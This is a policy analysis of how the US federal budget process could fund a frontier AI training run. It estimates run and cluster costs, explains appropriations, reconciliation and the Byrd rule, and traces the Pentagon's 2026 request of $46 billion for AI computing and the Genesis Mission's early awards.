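# Could Washington Pay for a Frontier AI Training Run? Budget Procedure, Politics and Procurement

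## How Congress commits money, and what a training run costs

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. In the United States, private companies carry out and pay for these runs. Since 2024, a few people in and around Washington have proposed that the federal government do this work itself, or predicted that it will. Congress mostly determines whether the government could spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on a single AI effort, and whether it could do so faster or on a larger scale than the companies. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only after Congress has appropriated it by law.

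The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its annual report of 19 November 2024 was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" (quoted in MeriTalk) to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or beat people at every kind of mental work. The commission wanted multiyear contracting authority for the program but named no sum. Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that Washington would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the largest computing cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by around the same time.

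### A run, a cluster and a programme

"The cost of a model" can mean three different sums, which differ so much that people can't settle whether Washington can afford frontier AI until they agree on which one they mean.

The smallest is the computing time for the final run. Labs seldom publish its cost, so outsiders estimate it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a study of 45 models, took the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking gear, charged each run for the share of the hardware's useful life it used, and added the electricity. Estimates based on public cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses similar estimates up to July 2026 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. It puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times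 the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That growth, over a little more than three years, is about a doubling each year, somewhat slower than the 2.4-fold annual growth Epoch AI calculated in 2024.

The second sum is the price of the cluster, meaning the linked chips and the buildings that house them. Whoever builds a cluster pays for all of it, however short the run. If a run takes three months on hardware that lasts four years, it uses up a sixteenth of the hardware's life, so a $500 million charge for the run implies a cluster worth $8 billion. The largest sites cost far more, partly because companies also use them to serve customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a data center drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. This figure comes from a seller and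 is more than a year old, so it is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

A multi-year programme costs still more, because the final run is a small part of the work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs behind released models. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and basic research. A latecomer might skip some of that exploration by copying what already works. Epoch AI looked for this pattern at two Chinese companies and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, so the evidence is inconclusive. Budgets are also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. At Huang's price, a programme that bought one gigawatt-scale cluster and later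 a successor of the same size would spend more than $100 billion, not counting researchers' pay.

If a company agreed to rent out a finished cluster for a few months, the government would have to fund only the run itself, and a few hundred million dollars is a small item in the federal budget. But the 2024 proposals describe a national effort that would train one model after another, probably on secure sites. The government would then have to buy clusters or sign long leases on them, with no paying customers to share the cost. The realistic federal price is therefore the second or third sum, tens of billions of dollars at the least. Current federal spending is far lower. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, put federal AI research at roughly $3 billion a year, against a target of $32 billion that a national commission had set three years earlier (SCSP 2024).

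### From request to payment

The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. Work on a budget starts about eighteen months before the fiscal year does, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, sends agencies planning guidance in the spring. The president must send the request to Congress by the first Monday of the following February, and the money is due that October. An official who thinks of a new cluster in spring 2027 is therefore normally planning for October 2028. If the cost of a run keeps doubling every year, it will nearly triple in those eighteen months.

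Congress acts on the request through two kinds of law, authorizations and appropriations. An authorization creates or continues a programme and may set a ceiling on its spending, but it usually provides no money. Congress may therefore have "authorized" billions for AI without providing any of it. An appropriation lets an agency commit Treasury money, up to a stated amount and for a stated purpose and period. Appropriations can fall well short of authorizations. SCSP found that many research agencies were receiving less than the levels Congress had authorized for them in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

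The permission an appropriation gives is called budget authority. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then apportions it, releasing it to the agency in portions, by period or by project. For example, in *OMB Approved Apportionment* (2025), a letter dated 13 November 2025, the day after a government shutdown ended, a single OMB official set the amounts available in various Pentagon accounts. Next the agency signs a contract or awards a grant, which creates an obligation, a legal commitment to pay. The payment itself, which may come years later, is an outlay.

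Officials cannot reorder these steps to save time. Under the Antideficiency Act, a federal employee may not commit money before Congress appropriates it, or commit more than Congress has appropriated. An employee who does so can be fired, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime carrying up to two years in prison, though prosecutors appear never to have brought such a case. An old exception lets the armed forces buy necessities such as food, fuel and medical supplies on credit, but it does not cover AI chips. A federal contracting officer therefore needs budget authority on the day of signing and cannot order chips against money expected next year, as a company's board can.

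For anything large and new, most of the delay is the wait for an appropriation, and the usual obstacle is the Senate. Its rules let senators prolong debate on most bills until 60 of the 100 vote to end it. One party rarely holds 60 seats, so most spending laws need votes from both parties.

The fiscal 2026 defense bill is a fair example of a recent appropriations cycle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026), the administration released its request in stages between 2 May and 26 June 2025, months after the legal deadline. The House passed a bill on 18 July by 221 votes to 209. A Senate committee approved its own version on 31 July, but the full Senate never took it up. The fiscal year began with no funding law in place, and a 42-day lapse in funding followed. A stopgap then ran to 30 January 2026, and a second lapse lasted slightly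 longer than a weekend. President Trump signed the full-year act on 3 February, after it passed the Senate by 71 to 29 and its last House vote by 217 to 214. By then, nine months had passed since the first part of the request was released, and a third of the fiscal year was over.

### Four routes to an appropriation

The first route is the annual appropriations process. The bill just described is one of its twelve bills, and the money Congress provides in them is called discretionary spending. These bills can carry very large sums. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion, about $230 billion more than the act for 2026. However, the annual route cannot guarantee when the money will arrive.

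When the annual bills are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running, usually at last year's level. This is almost no use to a new AI programme. The stopgap of November 2025 barred the Pentagon from starting new research and development programmes or raising production rates on existing ones. Fiscal 2027 has also begun under a stopgap. The House cleared it on 1 September 2026 (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), and it expires on 11 December. More than 150 new military programmes face delay under it, according to *Media Monitor* (Newsroom America 2026), which summarizes reporting by Breaking Defense. The annual bills were still unfinished at the end of November. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriator, who expected only another stopgap, lasting until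 February or March.

Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, into a stopgap, and the White House has asked for several this time, including money for its Golden Dome missile defense. An AI programme with support in both parties could get an exception too. Whether the next stopgap allows new work matters to the Pentagon, which asked Congress in 2026 for money for its own AI computing.

Reconciliation, the third route, avoids the 60-vote problem. Congress first adopts a budget resolution instructing particular committees to change spending or taxes by set amounts. The Senate then limits debate on the resulting bill, so a simple majority can pass it. However, under the Byrd rule, senators can strike provisions that do not change spending or revenue, or that change them only incidentally to some other aim. A plain grant for data centers should survive, but rules on who may use the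 model or how its builders must test it probably would not.

Republicans used this route for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on 4 July 2025, a little over four months after the House first voted on the budget resolution behind it. The Senate passed it on a tie-breaking vote. The act provided $156.2 billion for defense, of which $152.3 billion was for the Pentagon and $3.9 billion for the nuclear weapons agency. This was mandatory spending, meaning it was provided by a law other than the annual appropriations bills, and most of it is available for new commitments until September 2029. The act is the clearest recent proof that Congress can provide more than $100 billion for new purposes without any votes from the minority party.

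Senate appropriators object to reconciliation money because it arrives once, and a stopgap funding bill does not renew it when it runs out. When the administration asked for $43.4 billion of it to begin multiyear munitions contracts, the Senate Appropriations Committee called this "at best, a contradiction in terms." Appropriators have an interest in objecting, since reconciliation makes their own bills less important, but their complaint applies with some force to AI. One reconciliation bill could buy a computing cluster, but replacing it three years later would take another law, and perhaps another Congress in which the same party controls both chambers and the White House.

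The last route is a supplemental, an appropriation outside the annual cycle, often for a war or a disaster. Congress can designate the money as emergency spending, which exempts it from the limits it sets on annual spending. A supplemental still needs 60 votes in the Senate, and how quickly it passes depends on how many legislators agree that there is an emergency. Congress often attaches it to a bill that has to pass anyway. In December 2024, for example, it attached disaster relief, including $3.4 billion for Pentagon accounts, to a stopgap funding bill.

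### Moving money that Congress has already provided

A president in a hurry might prefer to use money that Congress has already appropriated. The Pentagon entered fiscal 2026 with $382.4 billion in earlier appropriations that it had not yet committed and could still use, but Congress had assigned all of that money to particular purposes.

*Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* (Riccard and Fiorentino, 2023) distinguishes reprogramming, which shifts money within one account, from a transfer, which moves it from one account to another. Agencies may generally reprogram money unless a statute restricts it, often by requiring notice to the appropriations committees, but they may transfer money only if a statute specifically allows it.

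The fiscal 2026 appropriations act caps the Pentagon's transfers at $6 billion. The cap was $4.25 billion in fiscal 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). The secretary of defense needs OMB's approval and must find the transfer necessary in the national interest. The money must go to a higher-priority item that meets an unforeseen military requirement, and it may never go to an item that Congress has already refused. If Congress refuses a president's request for an AI cluster, the president therefore cannot use a transfer to pay for it.

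Six billion dollars is about 0.7 percent of the act's $839.2 billion. It would cover the computing time for several frontier runs, if a cluster were available to rent, or roughly a tenth of the cost of a gigawatt-scale data center. The everyday controls are much tighter than this ceiling. The Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) lists a $15 million limit on shifting money between the main activities of an operations account without prior approval from Congress. One request the department submitted for such approval in fiscal 2026 covered $40 million in all, and its stated reasons for needing approval included the start of new programmes.

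Presidents have pushed against these limits. The Congressional Research Service recorded that, starting in March 2019, the Pentagon made $6.3 billion in defense money available for barriers on the Mexican border through three actions that relied on a law about counterdrug support. A determined administration can therefore find several billion dollars without a new appropriation, but that episode does not suggest it could find $50 billion.

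### A $100 billion example

Suppose the president signs a law on 1 January 2027 that gives the Department of Energy $100 billion for data centers and AI chips, available for new commitments until September 2031. All the budget authority falls in fiscal 2027, but the commitments (obligations) and payments (outlays) continue into later years. The obligations and outlays below are invented to show the usual pattern.

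| Fiscal year | New budget authority ($bn) | Obligations ($bn) | Outlays ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 30 | 5 |
| 2028 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 2029 | 0 | 20 | 35 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 2031 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the first nine months the department signs contracts for sites, power equipment and a first batch of chips, but pays little, because builders bill as they build and chip suppliers bill on delivery. Commitments peak in the second year and payments in the third. The Treasury borrows as bills fall due, so a law that appropriates $100 billion adds only $5 billion to the deficit in its first year. An appropriation alone doesn't guarantee orders, so a chipmaker deciding whether to reserve factory space would watch the obligations column, which records signed contracts.

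Congress could instead provide $20 billion a year for five years. The total would be the same, but the department could sign only $20 billion in contracts in the first year, and suppliers would have to count on four more votes for the rest. Multiyear contracts would partly solve this problem, but Congress restricts them. Under the fiscal 2026 act, the Pentagon may not begin a multiyear procurement contract worth more than $500 million unless the act specifically provides for it, and the act lists only missiles and missile interceptors for such contracts. This explains why the 2024 commission asked for multiyear contracting authority as well as money.

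The Pentagon's reconciliation money gives a real pace to set beside the invented one. The department had until 2029 to commit it but planned to use the whole amount in fiscal 2026, as Breaking Defense (2026) found in a plan it obtained. It started slowly. By the Senate appropriators' account, only half was under obligation almost a year after the law passed, a slower rate than for ordinary appropriations. Then came a rush. Roll Call's *DOD spent record fiscal 2026 funds at breakneck pace in final weeks* (2026) has the department committing roughly $60 billion between late July and 30 September. By the end of the fiscal year it had obligated $148.5 billion out of $152.4 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Obligates 97.5% of $152.4 Billion OBBBA Funding* (2026), which reproduces the Pentagon's own early estimate. ("Department of War" is the administration's secondary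 name for the Defense Department.)

That is almost $150 billion committed within fifteen months of the bill's signing, considerably faster than the pace in the table. It is a generous guide to how quickly an AI programme could commit money, for two reasons. First, the Pentagon was spreading the money over many programmes, with shipyards and missile makers it already had under contract, whereas a department buying its first giant AI cluster would have to choose sites, secure power and write the contracts from scratch. Second, under a 1985 deficit-control law, any money the Pentagon had not obligated by 1 October faced an automatic cut of 8.3 percent. Such a deadline encourages officials to sign contracts quickly, but it is hard to tell from a signed contract when anything will work.

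### Three intervals

A government can be quick at one stage and slow at the next, and a single figure for the total time doesn't show this difference. Three intervals separate the stages, and they apply equally to a bomb project and a chip subsidy.

*Proposal to law* runs from the first formal proposal, such as a president's request or a bill, to the signing of the law that provides the money. *Law to first award* runs from that signing to the first binding contract or grant. *First award to working result* runs from that contract or grant until what Congress paid for works, such as when a factory ships chips, a crew lands on the Moon or a cluster trains a model. The fourth measure is the amount that a single decision committed. Without it, a quick $50 million grant would look like a better precedent than a slow $50 billion programme.

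Choosing the start and end dates takes some judgment. Agencies sometimes begin with money left over from an older law, so the first award comes before the new law, and "working" can mean a ribbon-cutting or full output. For the first interval, the slower of the two defense laws described above took about twice as long as the other. The annual act for fiscal 2026 took nine months, while the reconciliation law took a little over four, counted from the House's first vote on its budget resolution.

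## The Pentagon's 2026 request for its own AI computing

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion for AI computing, most prominently for government-owned data centers. That is close to the price of a gigawatt-scale cluster, so what happens to the request is good evidence of whether Washington can provide money on the scale that frontier AI needs. All $46 billion depended on a new reconciliation bill, which Congress had not passed by early December.

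The AI money was part of a much larger plan. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) opens with President Trump's announcement on 7 January 2026 that the military budget for 2027 should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. The White House adopted that total, an increase of 44 percent, in *Budget 2027*. The Pentagon's share was $1.45 trillion, of which it wanted $1.1 trillion through the annual bills and $350 billion through reconciliation. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, presented the request to reporters on 21 April, according to the defense publisher Janes.

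### How the published figures fit together

Press coverage gave different sums for what sounded like the same project. The military news site Defence Blog described a $4.2 billion line. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* described a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal." MeriTalk reported $46 billion, as part of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems.

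The annex to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists every account. It shows that the full request was $46 billion, under the name "Sovereign AI Infrastructure," and that the two smaller figures are parts of it.

| Part of the request | Who would spend it | Type of money | Amount ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal: secure data centers, AI chips and supercomputers | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Procurement | 29.5 |
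| Other equipment for AI systems | Defense Information Systems Agency | Procurement | 4.2 |
| Operations and upkeep of supporting facilities | Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance | 12.3 |
| Total | | | 46.0 |

There are two other discrepancies in the figures. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service, lists $12.4 billion in operations money for the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks. That figure apparently includes $85 million that DISA requested for run-down buildings. Some tables also show $30.5 billion where others show $29.5 billion, because the same equipment line included $1 billion for a proposed National Security Investment Fund.

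None of this money was to come from the annual bills. The Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026), which sets out the case for the AI Arsenal, lists the Arsenal's discretionary request as zero and shows no funding for it in 2025 or 2026. Two smaller AI items, $2.4 billion for a classified effort and $500 million for demonstration projects, depended on the same reconciliation bill.

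### What the money would have bought

The $29.5 billion was to build hardened data centers at several sites at once and then fill them with a first fleet of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. The centers would have been secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence. The Pentagon's stated reason was that its offices had been wasteful in buying small, unconnected GPU clusters as needs arose, and officials expected one large buyer to get better prices. An official told DefenseScoop that the new centers would serve the whole federal government as well as the military.

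Despite the word "sovereign," the Department of War also wanted to pay for some computing that contractors would own and operate. The plan also included computers in shipping containers that troops could take into the field.

At the price per gigawatt that Nvidia's chief executive gave in 2025, $29.5 billion would buy roughly half a gigawatt of computing, or somewhat less after paying for hardened buildings and security accreditation. That would still be a much larger cluster than the $8 billion one that a $500 million run implies. The AI Arsenal could therefore have carried out a frontier run if the Pentagon had put most of the chips in one place, but the plan was to spread them over several sites.

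The Department of War justified the $29.5 billion in a single paragraph, which appears three times in the book with small changes. The entry does not specify the number of chips, locations, power requirement or delivery dates. Its title, "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal Strategy Development," suggests that officials had not yet settled the strategy. The same book lists quantities and award dates for a radiation-detection purchase of about $5 million that was already under way.

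The office in charge had little experience of buying at this scale. The AI Arsenal belonged to the undersecretary for research and engineering, whose main procurement fund helps small firms put new technology into production. The largest award in that fund's history was $49.7 million, according to the department. The office would have had to sign contracts worth several hundred times that in total, so it is doubtful that the first award would have come quickly even if Congress had passed the law quickly.

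### Training models or running them

Neither budget document mentions frontier models. The passage on AI infrastructure in the Department of War's overview mentions training once, in a phrase about regional computing centers that would "support a strategic training core." The justification book's entry for the AI Arsenal does not mention training.

The phrase most likely means a central site for training models, with other centers running them near the military's regional commands. But training also includes adapting a finished commercial model to classified data, which needs a small fraction of the computing that a frontier run does. The Pentagon listed intelligence reports, cyber operations, manufacturing and maintenance as uses for its demonstration projects, and models that companies had already built could handle all of these. The armed forces were also bringing commercial models into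 their operations when the request came out.

So the Pentagon asked for frontier-scale hardware without stating a frontier-scale purpose. Approval from Congress would have shown that Washington can pay for large clusters, but not that Congress wants the government to compete with the companies that train the leading models. Still, a later administration that wanted to compete would already have owned much of the equipment it needed.

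### Why the administration chose reconciliation

The Pentagon had obtained $152.3 billion by the same route a year earlier, through the 2025 reconciliation law.

Trump signed that law 129 days after the House first voted on the budget resolution, on 25 February 2025. The Senate had adopted a narrower resolution four days before that vote, and the two chambers did not agree on a common text until 10 April. The House Armed Services Committee approved the defense provisions on 29 April, and the House passed the whole bill by one vote on 22 May. The Senate passed an amended version on 1 July, and the House accepted the changes on 3 July. Trump signed the bill the next day, 85 days after the chambers had agreed on the resolution.

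Putting the extra money in the annual bills would have required Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats wanted concessions in return. Insinna (2026) reports in *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* that when House appropriators released a defense bill of about $1 trillion in June 2026, their top defense Democrat, Betty McCollum, objected that the money came at the expense of areas such as education. Adding another $350 billion to the same bill would have made bargaining much harder. Reconciliation let the administration avoid that bargaining, provided that Republicans stayed united.

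It also avoided the usual ban on new programmes under a stopgap continuing resolution, which applies only to the money that resolution provides. A reconciliation law would have supplied separate money, so the Pentagon could have started on its data centers while the annual bills were late.

However, two things that had helped in 2025 were missing in 2026. The first was a larger bill that could include the defense money. The 2025 law was mainly a tax bill, and Republicans badly wanted to pass it because the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of that year. This gave even members who cared little about defense spending a strong reason to vote for it.

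The second was draft legislation. In 2025 the House Armed Services Committee wrote its provisions first, and the Pentagon based its budget on them. Its *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* describes a later request for $113.3 billion as "88 percent aligned" with the committee's version. In 2026 the Pentagon put $350 billion in its budget before anyone had introduced a bill. Federal Budget IQ noted that Congress had no legislation to consider.

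### What the Byrd rule allows

A reconciliation bill is also subject to the Byrd rule, which lets any senator object that a provision is "extraneous." The Senate's presiding officer rules on the objection, normally following the advice of the parliamentarian, the chamber's nonpartisan adviser on procedure. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, the threshold that reconciliation is meant to avoid.

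The rule covers provisions with little or no bearing on the budget and provisions outside the jurisdiction of the committee that wrote them. It also covers provisions that add to deficits after the years the bill covers, unless other provisions in the same part of the bill offset the increase.

The Pentagon's $46 billion should have passed every test, since it was plainly spending, was under the Armed Services committees' jurisdiction, and was temporary. An exemption from environmental review to speed up construction would have been more vulnerable.

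Skilled drafting can get a provision past the Byrd rule, but the provision still needs a majority. For example, the House version of the 2025 bill barred states from regulating AI for ten years, which had no obvious budget effect. Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, and the parliamentarian eventually accepted it. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

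The restriction on later deficits matters most for a lasting program. Congress could not easily use reconciliation to promise an AI agency $20 billion a year indefinitely, because that would add to deficits after the period the bill covers, and senators could strike the provision unless the bill included matching savings. The rule therefore favors large sums with an end date, which is what appropriators dislike about reconciliation money.

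### The $350 billion package in 2026

AI infrastructure made up 13 percent of the package. The Department of War requested $113.1 billion for the defense industrial base, including $48.7 billion for critical minerals. It also requested $53.6 billion for drones and defenses against them, $47 billion for munitions, and another $36 billion mostly for barracks and other facilities. The rest was for missile defense, ships, aircraft and satellites.

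These were central parts of the Pentagon's plans. Todd Harrison, a defense budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, said the package was not "a bunch of lower priority items" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. Perhaps the administration hoped that Republicans would not want to leave missiles and F-35 fighters unfunded. If so, the popularity of the other items would have helped the AI money pass.

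By June, leading Republicans were saying publicly that the bill would fail. *'A terrible risk': Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Mitch McConnell, who chairs its defense subcommittee, did not believe it would happen. In the House, Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican swing vote, said a new reconciliation bill was "not happening." Byron Callan, an analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, estimated that Republicans could lose only one or two votes in the House, which made Fitzpatrick's vote important.

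Lindsey Graham, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, and August Pfluger, who led a large group of House conservatives, promised legislation for the package. But Republicans had already spent months on two reconciliation bills in about a year, and Graham died unexpectedly later in 2026.

The Pentagon's options for saving part of the package did not favor data centers. Congress might have moved some items into a supplemental spending bill for the war with Iran, though Callan thought $50 billion to $70 billion was a more realistic size for that bill than $350 billion. Emil Michael, the undersecretary whose office would have run the AI Arsenal, said in June that the Pentagon might instead give up some "exquisite weapons" in its regular budget to make room for cheap drones.

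Callan also pointed out that advanced programmes like the drone effort "don't employ a lot of people who vote," whereas missile and aircraft factories do. A data center has a similar weakness, because building one creates many jobs for a year or two but running it takes a small staff.

The House appropriators' bill of 10 June kept close to the Pentagon's discretionary request and left the $350 billion package to reconciliation. The discretionary request included nothing for the AI Arsenal, so a bill based on it would fund the Arsenal only if appropriators added the money themselves. The technology spending that Insinna singles out is small by comparison: $1 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, $1.4 billion for work on drones and counter-drone systems, and $2.9 billion for a group of industrial and technology programmes.

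By August, three of the four congressional committees that review the defense request had finished their versions (McDougall 2026, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*). Senate appropriators did not release theirs until 16 November. By then Democrats had won the midterm elections, so Republicans had only until January to pass a party-line bill. On 23 November Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate defense subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). Coons opposed the package, but his judgment was consistent with the few weeks remaining. By 5 December the request had been public for 228 days, almost 100 days longer than the entire 2025 law had taken, and Congress had not passed the law the request needed.

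### What the Senate draft rescued

The Senate draft bill would move nearly $69 billion of the administration's reconciliation request into ordinary annual funding, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans.

The committee did this without raising the total. Its $1.07 trillion bill was $25 million below the Pentagon's discretionary request. It made room partly by paying for submarines and other large ships in installments. Anything the committee moved into the bill therefore displaced something else, so it had to decide which of the Pentagon's reconciliation items to prioritize.

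Its choices clearly favored weapons already in production:

| Item | Requested through reconciliation ($bn) | In the Senate draft ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiyear munitions contracts | 43.4 | 40.6 |
| Golden Dome missile defense | 17.5 | 9.4 |
| F-35 fighters | about 13 | 5.7 |
| Autonomous warfare group (drones) | 53.6 | 3.0 |

These four items come to almost $59 billion. If they all count toward the $69 billion, about $10 billion remains for everything else in the package, including minerals, satellites, barracks and AI. Even if the committee had given all of that to AI computing, the Pentagon would have received less than a quarter of what it asked for. The drone programme, which kept about 6 percent of its request, is probably the best guide to how new technology programmes fare in this process.

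The draft was also not close to becoming law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is a committee print, a working text that the committee prepares before it debates and votes. The House and Senate would then have to agree on one version, and Beinart reports that Coons expected the final total to be closer to $1 trillion. A smaller total would leave even less room for a new programme. Another stopgap would not fund the AI Arsenal either, because it would extend the previous year's funding, and the programme had none.

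### One-time money for a lasting programme

Reconciliation can provide, in one law, a sum that would be hard to match through the annual process. A lump sum suits the early stages of an AI programme because a buyer who has all the money for a data center at the start can order the power equipment, buildings and chips together. With annual installments, the Pentagon might finish a building and then wait for Congress to fund the computers.

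Senate appropriators accept that one-time money can be useful, but they want it to supplement steady annual funding. When the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) announced the draft bill, it quoted McConnell's view that deterrence is "a project bigger than one-time surges of cash." Lawrence (2026) reports in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that the committee warned that relying on a reconciliation bill, which may not pass, "threatens" Golden Dome.

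In its explanatory statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee argued in part that one-time funding weakens suppliers' incentive to invest their own money in research and factories, because they invest when they can count on future orders. This argument is persuasive for missiles, since the US military is the main customer and a missile production line has little other use. It is much less persuasive for AI chips, because Nvidia and its suppliers expand to serve private companies and would do so whether or not the Pentagon placed an order.

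The objection is stronger for the costs that follow the first purchase. More than a quarter of the AI request, $12.3 billion, was operation and maintenance money. Some of it was for one-off work such as overdue repairs and upgrades to secure rooms, but electricity, staff and upkeep cost money every year. An owner who wants to keep up with the frontier also has to replace its AI chips after a few years.

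The Pentagon's published plans included no obvious way to pay for that. The Department of War's justification book lists less than $1.2 billion in planned discretionary funding for 2028 through 2031 combined for the equipment line that held the AI Arsenal, and other programmes share that line. Officials may have intended to ask for more later, perhaps through another reconciliation bill. Without more funding, the government would have owned a large computing fleet in 2029 with little money to replace the chips.

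Relying entirely on reconciliation also left the programme with no fallback. If the Pentagon had put even $1 billion for the AI Arsenal in its discretionary request, appropriators would have had an existing item to expand, and officials could have chosen sites and arranged power while Congress argued over the rest. The drone group had such an item, and the House bill gave it $1 billion, while the Senate draft added $3 billion. The AI Arsenal had none, so it needed either a party-line bill that Republicans could not pass or appropriators willing to take money from an existing programme to create a new one.

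## The Genesis Mission and the limits of an executive order

The Pentagon's AI Arsenal could not begin without a new law, but the Department of Energy began an AI programme within weeks of a presidential order because it used money it already had. President Trump signed the order on 24 November 2025. It created the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, and directed the department to build a computing and data platform for it. The order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, but Kovac (2026) points out in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that it had no defined budget at the time.

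The Genesis Mission's aims were also much broader than building a bomb. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts 26 separate challenges on top of the platform, from fusion power to digitizing old nuclear records. Most of them grew out of existing projects at the department's 17 national laboratories. This made the mission easy to start but hard to explain to Congress.

### What an order can redirect

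The Genesis Mission order gave the energy secretary until the end of March 2026 to produce a cybersecurity plan for the mission's data, and until that summer to demonstrate a first version of the platform. An executive order can set such tasks and deadlines but cannot create budget authority, so the department had to find appropriations whose purposes already covered the work.

It had plenty of room to do so. Congress funds the department's Office of Science, the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences, mainly through one large sum. The fiscal 2026 appropriation was $8.25 billion. Its wording, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Volume 4* (2026), reserves only $227 million, for running the office. Congress divides the rest among broad fields such as physics and biology in tables and an explanatory statement that accompany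 the law. A project that trains a model on protein data is biology and can also be part of Genesis, so officials can favor AI proposals within each field without moving money between fields.

How far agencies can steer money toward a favored programme depends partly on custom. According to FAS's *One Year into the Trump Administration*, agencies had always followed Congress's explanatory statements, and under a full-year stopgap they followed the previous year's. The Department of Energy broke with this practice in fiscal 2025. An administration willing to do so again could direct more money to such a programme, though appropriators could respond by writing tighter limits into law.

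### The first two rounds of awards

Congress had funded part of the Genesis Mission almost five months before Trump signed the order. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the department $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. The civilian provision, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025), directed the national laboratories to prepare scientific data for AI training and to begin work on "self-improving" models for science. Researchers would get access to the models through an "American science cloud." The department had until 30 September 2026 to commit the money.

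The first awards followed less than three weeks later. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the department announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at national laboratories, in the second week of December 2025. Two of the main recipients, the American Science Cloud and the Transformational AI Models Consortium, took their names from the reconciliation provision. The laboratories already worked for the department and had staff and computers in place, which probably explains much of the speed. The first awards came about five months after the reconciliation law was signed.

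The second round was an open competition and took longer. The department announced $293 million in March 2026. Small teams could win $500,000 to $750,000, and large teams $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Liu (2026) in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. On 22 July the department selected 278 projects, 168 of them led by universities. Selection was not a commitment to provide funding, since the department still had to negotiate each award, according to a note at the end of the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Another 12 large awards followed on 8 October, worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

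The two rounds totaled $613 million, more than twice what the reconciliation law had provided. IFP traces most of the money to the department's regular annual appropriations and to funds the laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing. A similar Biden administration proposal, FASST, never got past the planning stage. Trump's order therefore made a difference, mainly by changing how the department used its existing budget.

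### How much of the $5 billion was new

On the day the department announced the 278 projects, the White House said federal agencies would put $5 billion into AI for science. About 15 agencies had joined by November. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. Congress had passed no law to provide the money, so the pledge was a plan to use agencies' existing budgets and some money they hoped to receive later.

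The agencies itemized less than half of it. The figures below come from Skinner (2026) and from AIP, the American Institute of Physics.

| Agency | Pledge | Amount ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Fiscal 2027 funds | over 1,300 |
| Defense | Fiscal 2026 funds | over 200 |
| NSF | 20 automated laboratories, over four years | 400 |
| NSF | Data centers for research, and planning grants | 83 |
| NSF | Competition to build AI datasets | 100 |
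| Energy | Research awards, from its own budget | over 250 |
| Total | | about 2,330 |

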